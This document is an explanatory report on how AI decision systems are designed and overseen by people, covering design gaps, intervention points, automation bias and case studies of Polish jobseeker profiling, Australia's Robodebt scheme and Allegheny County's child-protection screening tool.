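# How AI decision systems are designed, how organisations use them, and frameworks for human intervention

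## Designed use, actual use and human intervention points

An AI decision system takes in information about a case, such as a loan application or an X-ray, and returns a score, a ranking, a recommendation or a decision. When the decision matters, the organisation using the system typically gives a person the job of catching its errors. How well that works depends on who the person is, which cases come up, how much time there is, and whether the person can reject the system's output, all of which the designers had to guess in advance.

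In a hypothetical case, a software company builds a tool that scores loan applications. Its designers assume that a loan officer will spend ten minutes on each application, read the documents behind the score, and overrule the score when the documents warrant it. A bank buys the tool, cuts its lending team to one officer and sends her 400 applications a day, which leaves her about a minute for each. The software still works as the company built it, but the human check on it is mostly gone because nobody can read three months of bank statements in a minute.

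The design gap is the difference between the conditions a system's designers assumed and the conditions in which an organisation uses it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has collected real examples. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a dozen assumptions about human oversight that tend to fail in practice, including the assumption that the people checking the system have the authority to decide and a working way to override it.

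The terms "provider" and "deployer" come from the European Union's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Here, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. One body can be both, as when a public agency builds a tool for its own use.

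The loan officer is the operator, which from here on means anyone who works with the system's outputs, however well prepared. The Act uses "operator" for companies in the supply chain, including importers and distributors. The EDPS uses it for a person with proper training and enough authority to override the system, although whether people in this role have either is usually in doubt. A loan officer with one minute to decide and a nervous manager might not meet the EDPS definition.

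The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the company wrote "allow ten minutes per application" in the manual, the bank is outside the intended purpose. If the designers assumed ten minutes but the company never stated it, the bank hasn't departed from anything the provider stated, yet the design gap is just as wide. A design gap can therefore arise without misuse or a decision by anyone, for example when caseloads grow.

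### The parts of an intervention point

An intervention point is a defined moment at which a person can check, change, stop or take over what the system does. Government policy already uses the term. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and quotes a Canadian directive under which high-impact federal decisions "cannot be made without having specific human intervention points". It also finds that the policies calling for "meaningful" human input never define it precisely. Breaking an intervention point into six parts makes it concrete enough to check.

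| Part | What the designers assumed | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Every application goes to review | Every application goes to review |
| Who acts | An experienced loan officer in a team | The same officer, alone |
| What she sees | The score, the reasons for it and the applicant's documents | The score and the reasons; the documents sit in another program |
| How long she has | Ten minutes | One minute |
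| What she may do | Approve, refuse or ask for more documents | The same on paper, but her manager queries every departure from the score |
| What happens if she does nothing | The application waits | At six o'clock the software issues the decision that the score implies |

The trigger is the same in both columns, so an auditor who checked only whether every case goes to a person would find nothing wrong. In other systems, the trigger itself is the weak part. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) lists risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and policy constraints as the usual triggers. These work only if someone has built them into the system. The EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty about a case and still continue if it has no explicit mechanism for handing the case over. A welfare eligibility tool, for instance, needs a rule that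 alerts a caseworker when a claimant's income records conflict with the declared income.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation must explicitly assign people to oversee AI, train them and give them a place in its structure. That often doesn't happen with AI agents, which are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction. The overseer is usually the user. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user must pursue their own goal while judging whether each step the agent proposes is accurate and safe.

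Displaying information on a screen does not ensure that the operator notices or understands it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the relevant information is available, whether the person notices it, and whether the person interprets it correctly. The loan officer's documents are barely available, and she misses the information in them because she has no time to open them. How much time a reviewer needs depends on the judgement involved. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes a moment, but deciding whether it shows a traffic offence takes longer, so a deployer that sets the same review time for both tasks will get at least one wrong.

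The operator's powers may be real or only nominal. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that by default ignores what the reviewer does. The bank's case is less clear-cut. The officer can depart from the score and her decision will stand, but she has to talk to her manager each time, and over 400 cases those conversations add up.

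### In the loop and on the loop

The two best-known arrangements differ in what happens if nobody acts (the last row of the table). With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A rule that the computer acts only if someone approves is a gate, and a rule that it acts unless someone vetoes within a set time is a switch. Scales that rank systems by level of automation can place these two rules on neighbouring steps, although the rules give the person quite different roles.

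Suppose the bank's officer gives each application the full ten minutes. In a working day of 400 minutes, she finishes 40 of the 400 applications. If she is in the loop, the other 360 applicants are still waiting that evening. Everyone can see the backlog, and the bank has to hire someone or openly lower its standards. If she is on the loop, the other 360 decisions go out without anyone having read them, and the bank's figures for the day don't show a problem.

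Baum and Laux count a person as in the loop if the output would not have taken effect without them. Someone whose signature is mandatory is therefore in the loop, however routine signing has become. Delay alone doesn't affect this, so a reviewer who must clear a whole day's decisions before any of them is released is also in the loop. Someone who reads last week's logs can only change future decisions. Labels such as "in the loop" apply to individual functions, not whole products. A self-driving car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. People can control that braking only by setting its thresholds beforehand.

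The term "human in the loop" has no settled meaning. Baum and Laux apply it to a judge who consults a risk score before deciding on parole. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* would call that "AI-in-the-loop". It reserves "human-in-the-loop" for systems that drive the decisions themselves and bring in a person selectively, and some of these are on-the-loop arrangements in the sense above. To interpret a claim that a product "has a human in the loop", a reader therefore needs to know whether the person or the system decides by default.

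The default may also change over a system's life. Almost all participants interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the present norm, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, described gradually letting go of the human as confidence in the system grows. The same person may work with the system before and after such a change, but the job becomes harder in at least one respect because, as Baum and Laux note, watching a process demands sustained vigilance without the engagement of taking part in it.

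Human oversight means monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the harm it may do. Baum and Laux would restrict the term to people on the loop. They argue that someone whose action the process requires is part of what needs overseeing. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to both take part in the process and oversee it, as when a radiologist uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its recurring errors. The wider definition seems more practical, because the only person in a position to catch an error is often the one already making the decision, and Baum and Laux accept that there may be no one else to appoint.

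### Override and automation bias

An override is any decision by the operator that departs from the system's output, whether or not the decision is right. For example, a loan officer overrides a scoring tool if she dislikes an applicant's address and refuses him despite his high score.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, add that people may stay with the output even when contradictory information is in front of them. The officer may miss a forged payslip because the tool raised no flag (an error of omission), or refuse a sound applicant because of a low score although the file shows that he has paid off the debt (an error of commission). The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found the bias in both novices and experts and concluded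 that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Training may still reduce it. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced system failures during training showed less of the bias afterwards.

An override rate, whether low or high, doesn't show by itself whether reviewers have automation bias. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could come from officers who never thought about the cases or from careful officers with a good tool. A better measure compares people's trust in the system with its actual accuracy. Green reports one such comparison, from a 2020 study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary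 Principle* (2026) recommends recording how often reviewers reject outputs, why, and how long they take, but warns that frequent correction isn't necessarily good oversight and that someone also has to read the individual cases.

### Presence, authority and effect

Much of the confusion about human oversight comes from treating three claims as one: that a person was present, that the person had authority, and that the person improved outcomes.

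Presence is the easiest to arrange and to prove. The loan officer, for example, is present for all 400 applications. Some laws require little else. Green argues that if a law restricts only "solely" automated decisions, any nominal human involvement satisfies its letter, which gives organisations a reason to add someone who rubber-stamps the decisions.

Authority means that the person can reject a decision and that the rejection takes effect. Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, according to the EDPS. Lack of authority also seems to affect how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed.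 Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding concerns perceived responsibility and does not show whether people with a choice oversee better.

Effect is the hardest of the three to establish, and authority doesn't guarantee it. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person also needs enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and intentions that fit the role. Even people who are competent and free to act can lack the right intentions. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. One version of the system was built to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than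 the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Intervention can also add errors when a person overrides sound outputs.

The three claims need different evidence. A staffing plan or a log of signatures shows presence. To establish authority, someone has to check what the software permits and what happened to the people who used their powers. To establish effect, someone has to compare outcomes with and without the review, or at least check whether reviewers catch outputs known to be wrong. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, similarly distinguish checking that a stop button exists from testing whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs. They concede that such testing is expensive and that results from one setting may not apply to another, which probably explains part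 of the appeal of checklists.

### Five deployments

Because evidence about effect is scarce, this section covers five deployments chosen largely because there are records of what operators did with the outputs, as well as what the rules allowed. The deployments are welfare offices in Poland and Australia, child-protection screening in Pennsylvania's Allegheny County, risk scores in American courts, diagnostic and warning tools in hospitals and clinics, and permission prompts in coding agents.

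The cases also differ in ways that help distinguish between explanations. A programmer may answer permission prompts one after another in the middle of other work, while a judge rules on one defendant at a time. The stakes range from help finding a job to a patient's diagnosis or a defendant's liberty. Results differ even where people's formal powers seem similar. Allegheny County's staff and American judges could both override their algorithms. Green cites an evaluation in which the county's staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and studies from several jurisdictions in which judges often overrode recommendations of release in order to detain people.

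The selection is biased because researchers, auditors and courts tend to look hardest at systems that have already caused trouble or controversy. Five well-documented deployments can therefore show how a design gap arises and affects the person in the middle, but not how common such gaps are.

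## Welfare offices in Poland and Australia

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish labour offices used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, each entitled to different help. Advisers could change any result, but they very rarely did. Over much the same period, the Australian government raised debts against benefit recipients using a calculation that officials usually did not check.

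### How the Polish system set a profile

In Poland in 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on a programme such as training or subsidised work, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025). The law gave priority to groups that together made up around 90% of the unemployed, so in practice local staff chose who got a place. The labour ministry wanted more influence over those choices. It had no direct authority over the offices, which belonged to local government, but it developed their software.

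The software answered eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions from the register, using details such as age, sex, education and time out of work. An adviser asked the jobseeker the other 16 in an interview and chose the answers from fixed lists. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry told advisers to keep these lists hidden in case people gamed the system. A jobseeker might be asked what they were ready to do to improve their chances of finding work, without knowing that the possible answers included moving house, going abroad and working without a contract.

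The software then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant that the person was supposedly harder to employ. It added up the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied the sums by set coefficients, and compared the result with fixed boundaries to produce a recommended profile.

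| Profile | Whom it was meant for | Help allowed |
|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | Job placement, plus other services (such as money to start a business) if the office could justify them |
| II | People who needed some support | The full range, including careers advice, training and subsidised jobs, as far as funds allowed |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | No regular programmes, only optional or outsourced schemes that few offices ran |

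AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 2% to 5% of the unemployed were in profile I, about two thirds in profile II and around 30% in profile III. For most people in profile III, the classification meant that the office offered them nothing.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that ministry officials and labour-office staff settled the questions and the first scores through discussion. A statistician later adjusted the formula to divide people in a pilot between the profiles in a ratio as close as possible to 20–60–20, rather than using data on who finds work to set the boundaries. The ministry then changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling parliament or the public, although it expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people.

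An adviser who disagreed with a profile could choose another one and type in a justification. The screen showed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded every change. The jobseeker could not formally appeal the profile, so the adviser was the only routine check on it.

### What advisers did with the power to change a profile

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a ministry letter saying that staff changed 0.58% of profiles. An early study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, published by the Polish digital rights organisation Fundacja Panoptykon, similarly found that staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. The study used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. Changes later became more common, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur still put them below 4%.

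Workload is part of the explanation. In 2014 each adviser had an average of 234 unemployed people, and the reform added the interviews without adding staff. Interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, according to ministry statistics, or about 20 seconds for each question the adviser had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Many took place in open-plan or shared offices, where a jobseeker might not want to mention an illness or a criminal record. Writing a justification took extra time, and the ministry could inspect it afterwards.

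AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change, and that practice varied with the culture of the local office. Offices with better employment results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses. One senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that he had staff "pick raisins", meaning offer training to motivated people from profile I because they would probably find jobs. This pressure affected who got a training place more than who got which profile, but it gave offices little reason to move anyone out of profile III. One adviser called it "a big plus" that she didn't have to take care of people in that group. Her office saw some of them only twice a year.

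Advisers also influenced results before the score appeared. They decided how to explain a question, whether to ask it, and which listed answer came closest to what the person had said. The list of 22 reasons for difficulty in finding work didn't include homelessness. For a homeless person, one adviser ticked "too much competition" if she thought employers objected to the missing address, and a lack of job-search skills if she thought the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score. AlgorithmWatch describes staff who adjusted decisions to meet the jobseeker's expectations, so their influence could also work in the jobseeker's favour.

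Automation bias alone probably doesn't explain these findings. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes advisers who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it, and attributes their reluctance to policy, organisation and hidden workarounds. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds the technology and the professional role of staff to these influences, and argues that earlier research focused too much on people's cognitive limits.

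The government withdrew the system in 2019 because of a legal challenge that had little to do with advisers. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have specified which personal data the tool could use. The Supreme Audit Office had also found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and 44% of labour offices had called it useless in their daily work.

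### What a low override rate can mean

The 0.58% override rate, like the 95% agreement rate in the VioGén audit, could reflect either rubber-stamping or an accurate tool. Suppose advisers change six profiles out of 1,000, an override rate of 0.6%, and all six changes are correct. They caught most of the formula's errors if it got ten people wrong, but only 3% of them if it got 200 wrong.

The spread of overrides between offices is more informative than the national average. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report that 32% of offices made no overrides in the first half-year. Poland had roughly two million registered unemployed people when work on the system began, and almost 350 offices, so an average office had nearly 6,000 people registered. Even if it profiled only half of them in those six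 months, it would have made about 17 overrides at the national rate. Some offices were much smaller than average, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly a third of all offices made none. Local habits or instructions seem more likely.

The same researchers surveyed staff at 190 offices in 2019 and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. A third said they usually or always left it alone, which is direct evidence that advisers let through results they disagreed with. But 58% said they usually or always corrected it, and another 9% did so about half the time. If "usually" means three times in four, advisers corrected nearly 60% of the results they doubted. An override rate of 4% would then mean that they doubted only about 7% of all results. This estimate is rough, and staff probably described their own conduct too favourably, but it suggests that advisers mostly agreed with the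 profiles they accepted.

The advisers' agreement with the profiles is weak evidence that the profiles were right. Advisers entered two thirds of the answers themselves, so an adviser who had steered the interview towards the profile she had in mind had no reason to override the result. An adviser who had met a jobseeker for only five minutes also had little basis for disagreeing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues concluded that the tool's construction failed basic methodological standards. The data on jobseekers were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions.

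It is also unclear what would make any of these profiles "right". The law required help to suit the person's needs, but nobody had analysed how the profiles related to those needs or to the chance of finding work. A loan score can be compared with later repayments, but the Polish profile was not tied to any such outcome. People in profile III who stayed unemployed might have done so because the office had stopped helping them, so their unemployment would not show that the profile was right.

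Even so, the survey, the interview times and the offices that never changed anything are fairly strong evidence that the check was weak. Finding out how many errors got through would require something like a second interview, by an adviser who had plenty of time and hadn't seen the score.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments. Centrelink compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total. Where the two income figures didn't match and the recipient supplied no better evidence, Centrelink spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from those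 averages.

In an example with simplified rules, a casual warehouse worker can claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She earns A$1,400 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She has no work for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$500 each time. Her earnings for the year are A$18,200, an average of A$700 a fortnight.

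| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$700 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$300 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is A$3,900, but she owes none of it. Every figure in the tax record is correct. The error comes from treating a yearly total as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. It most affects people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

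Centrelink had used averaging before, but officers had ordinarily investigated a mismatch first, by asking the recipient for payslips and contacting the employer if necessary. One payslip record would have cleared the warehouse worker. Staff still handled the cases in the scheme's first phase, but from 2016 an online system took over most of the work, and recipients had to find the evidence themselves. They received a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. Anyone who missed the letter or no longer had the payslips could be given a debt calculated from averaged income. At its height the system started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officers had previously handled in a year.

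The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the department responsible for social security policy had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind didn't fit the legislation, yet the proposal to cabinet indicated that no change in the law was needed. The commission also described the pressure to find savings. The government had counted the expected recoveries in its May 2015 budget, before the scheme had run at scale, so slowing down to check individual debts would have left a budget shortfall.

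In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed debts of more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$750 million of this. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

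### The two schemes compared

Polish advisers were in the loop. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the closest thing to a reviewer was the recipient, and a debt could stand unless she objected and produced evidence. She might have the payslips, but she had no training and no authority over the decision, and perhaps did not know that a letter had arrived.

Adding a Polish-style adviser to Robodebt probably wouldn't have helped much. An officer with five minutes, the yearly total and a button to accept or change the debt could not have spotted the warehouse worker's case. The earlier check could work because officers had time to obtain payslips. Doing that for 20,000 cases a week would have required far more officers, and much of the expected saving came from not employing them.

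In Poland, however, extra time alone would not have given the adviser anything like a payslip to compare the profile with. She might have understood the person better, but she would still have been weighing her own judgement against boundaries between profiles that the ministry had chosen to produce a particular split. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as fully automated when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. For the Polish ministry, that would have meant testing whether the profiles matched people's needs before relying on advisers to correct them.

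## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, anyone who suspects child abuse or neglect can call a hotline. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given county staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. Staff have gone against the tool far more often than Polish advisers changed profiles. For more than a year, a software fault gave staff some wrong scores, so researchers could check whether they followed those too.

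### From a phone call to a score

Staff call each report a referral. The law requires them to investigate some referrals, including those that allege sexual abuse or bodily injury. They can "screen in" most others, which sends a caseworker to investigate the family, or "screen out" and close them. A call screener questions the caller, looks the family up in county records, writes a report and runs the tool. A supervisor reads the report, the screener's recommendation and the tool's score, then decides whether to screen in the referral, so the supervisor is in the loop.

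The first version of the tool used records about the people named in the referral: demographic details, earlier dealings with child welfare, criminal history, behavioural health treatment and use of public assistance. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool turned these records into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years, and another estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care in the same period. The tool divided the estimates into twentieths, with 20 as the riskiest. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral.

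Suppose a referral concerns two sisters. The elder scores 19 for risk of another report and 8 for risk of foster care, and the younger scores 6 and 12. The supervisor sees the highest of these scores, 19. A foster-care score of 18 or more for either girl would also trigger a "mandatory screen-in" label, but the 19 is for another report, so no label appears. Despite its name, the label only set a default, and a supervisor could still screen the referral out by documenting a reason.

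Supervisors used this power often. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that supervisors screened out 21% of the children whose scores called for the label. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, staff screened out 34% of the referrals that carried it. The figures differ partly because one counts children and the other referrals, and because Cheng and colleagues used recalculated scores, which sometimes differed from those shown on screen.

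The county replaced the first version in late 2018. The second version predicts only foster-care placement, no longer uses public-assistance records, and takes some account of the type of allegation. It also has a low-risk default, which means staff screen out low-risk referrals unless a supervisor decides otherwise.

### Two years ahead or tonight

The designers wanted to help staff use the hundreds of data items the county holds on a family, especially when a call was vague or inconclusive. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) described the score as additional information, for use alongside clinical judgement. The designers also hoped the score would lead staff, who tend to concentrate on immediate danger, to consider longer-term risk.

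Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found that staff wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the tool estimated whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Staff asked callers, for example, whether there was food in the fridge and whether a parent was using drugs.

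The two judgements can conflict. One supervisor described teenagers who got high scores because of their families' records, although their only reported problem was missing school, which few people would call an emergency. In another case the score was low, but staff screened the referral in because the caller had made worrying allegations about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit.

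*AI Mismatches* (2025) uses the Allegheny tool as an example of a gap between what a model predicts and what its users need, and argues that developers could have identified the problem before building the tool. More accurate predictions of foster care wouldn't have closed that gap. Some of the staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed thought it was wrong to base screening on a two-year forecast at all. Others were willing to consider long-term risk but didn't know how much weight to give it.

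Most staff remembered being taught little more than how to run the tool, because the county withheld details of the model to stop them manipulating the inputs, much as the Polish ministry hid its lists of answers. Staff experimented to learn how the tool worked. They bet on what a score would be, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score.

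Most staff said the score played a minor part in their decisions, which may understate its influence. One screener said it had never changed her recommendation, but the researchers then watched her switch to screening in because the score was high. Supervisors and some screeners used it when they were unsure. Staff also faced pressure to comply. An analytics team discussed overrides of the mandatory label at monthly meetings, and some staff admitted agreeing with scores against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool.

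### What staff did with wrong scores

The fault was in the queries that fetched a family's records. Some returned zero when records existed, so the tool could treat a parent with a criminal record as having none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, but some were badly wrong. The fault created a natural experiment because it changed the scores without any researcher arranging it. Deliberately showing staff false scores about real children would have been unethical.

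The study covered 11,802 referrals, from August 2016 to December 2017, in which staff saw a score and could choose whether to investigate. It also used earlier referrals to check whether the tool had changed anything. The overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for. But among referrals whose recalculated scores qualified them for the mandatory label, the rate rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, so staff were evidently not ignoring the tool.

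Staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly either. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the rest. They screened in 66% of all referrals with the mandatory label but 57% of those labelled by mistake, so the rate for correctly labelled referrals must have been above 66%. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top of the scale, those scores made little difference to their decisions.

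Among referrals that should have carried the label, staff screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58% to 71%, because if the launch changed decisions, it should have changed them less where the score was wrong. Perhaps the tool led staff to pay more attention to long-term risk in all records, or perhaps there were too few badly wrong scores for an effect to show.

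Staff could have corrected for these scores without noticing that they were wrong. A screener who opened the records and saw a long history of neglect reports would probably have recommended an investigation whether the screen showed a score of 6 or 16. The family's children were protected in such a case because she could see the original records and had time to read them.

Investigators' later decisions somewhat support the screeners' choices. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others. The same family histories may have influenced the investigators, so their decisions aren't fully independent confirmation.

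### Racial disparity with and without staff

The scoring fault shows what staff did when the tool malfunctioned. Cheng and colleagues asked whether staff also improved on scores the tool had calculated as intended. They compared staff decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and no others. They mainly measured the gap between the screen-in rates for Black and white children.

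They first reported a gap of 20 percentage points for the score alone and 9 points for staff using it. The county then told them about errors in the data and supplied a new set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with these results:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
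|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held after the correction, but the comparison became less even. The researchers had chosen a cut-off of 15 partly because it gave an overall screen-in rate close to the real one. In the corrected data, the score alone would have screened in about 59% of these children, while staff screened in about 47%. A stricter cut-off would have made the comparison fairer, but it probably wouldn't have reversed the result, since in the first analysis staff decisions had a smaller gap than the score at every cut-off from 10 to 20.

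The table is also weak evidence that the tool reduced disparity, because the gap was almost as small before the county introduced it. Staff seem to have largely prevented the score from widening the gap.

Interviews with the same 13 staff suggest how staff decisions narrowed the racial gap in screen-in rates. Many thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and too low if they could pay for private therapists. Black families in the county appear more often in public records, so discounting that history lowered their screen-in rate more than white families'. In one case the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody, and the caseworker wanted to screen out the report because an investigation would achieve nothing. Five caseworkers said they consciously adjusted for racial bias in who gets reported, but for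 others the smaller gap was a by-product. A supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place in 2021, when staff were using a newer version of the tool, so they can only suggest why staff decided as they did in 2016 to 2018.

### When departing from the design helps

The designers allowed for overrides but did not intend staff to set aside the long-term forecast and judge mainly whether the child was currently safe. This habit made staff less dependent on the score, which helped when the score was wrong. If the county had trained staff to treat the two-year forecast as the main consideration, they might have overridden fewer scores and followed more of the faulty ones.

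Time alone doesn't explain the contrast with Poland. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about one every six minutes, which is little longer than the average Polish interview. But the Allegheny supervisors started from a written report by someone who had spoken to the caller and searched the records. They had information that the tool lacked, and they could ask for more.

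This advantage has limits. The fault corrupted the tool's copy of the data but not the originals. If a clerk had entered a conviction against the wrong father, the screener and the tool would both have relied on the same false record, and she might have caught the mistake only if the caller mentioned something that contradicted it.

Experience may also affect how screeners use the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. By 2021, four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues met had never done the job without the tool. Staff also believed they disagreed with it less than they once had, partly because they no longer expected anyone to act on their feedback. The results from 2016 and 2017 may therefore describe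 an unusually favourable period. They also come from one county, which was unusually open with researchers. In American courts, there is evidence that judges' overrides have made decisions worse.

The studies are weakest on whether the decisions were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared decisions with the corrected score. This shows that staff could undo a computing error, but not that the corrected score was a good guide to danger. A smaller racial gap than the score would have produced is an improvement only if the extra gap was unjustified, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that greater need in one group could justify some difference.

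The researchers also tried to measure accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as right if the child entered foster care within two years or was reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. At first, the score alone was more accurate, at 51.0% against 46.5% for staff. With the corrected data, staff were slightly more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

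Better data wouldn't settle the matter. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out that the decision to investigate can change the outcome the model is supposed to predict. An investigation may lead to a child's removal, which makes the high score look correct. It may also get the family help that keeps the child at home, which makes a justified investigation look like a mistake. A second call to the hotline may come from a parent in a custody dispute. None of the three studies measured whether children ended up safer.

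### The tool and its disputes in 2025 and 2026

The county still uses the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines it more exactly as the probability of safety issues so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. The difference matters because a child can come to harm without a judge ordering removal, and a screener who reads "harm" may mistake the score for a measure of immediate danger.

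*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) supports parts of the earlier Allegheny findings, using verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. Kawakami and colleagues had also found that staff struggled to use middling scores. Like Allegheny's staff, the caseworkers explained disagreements with the algorithm by pointing to its reliance on history and its failure to account for context.

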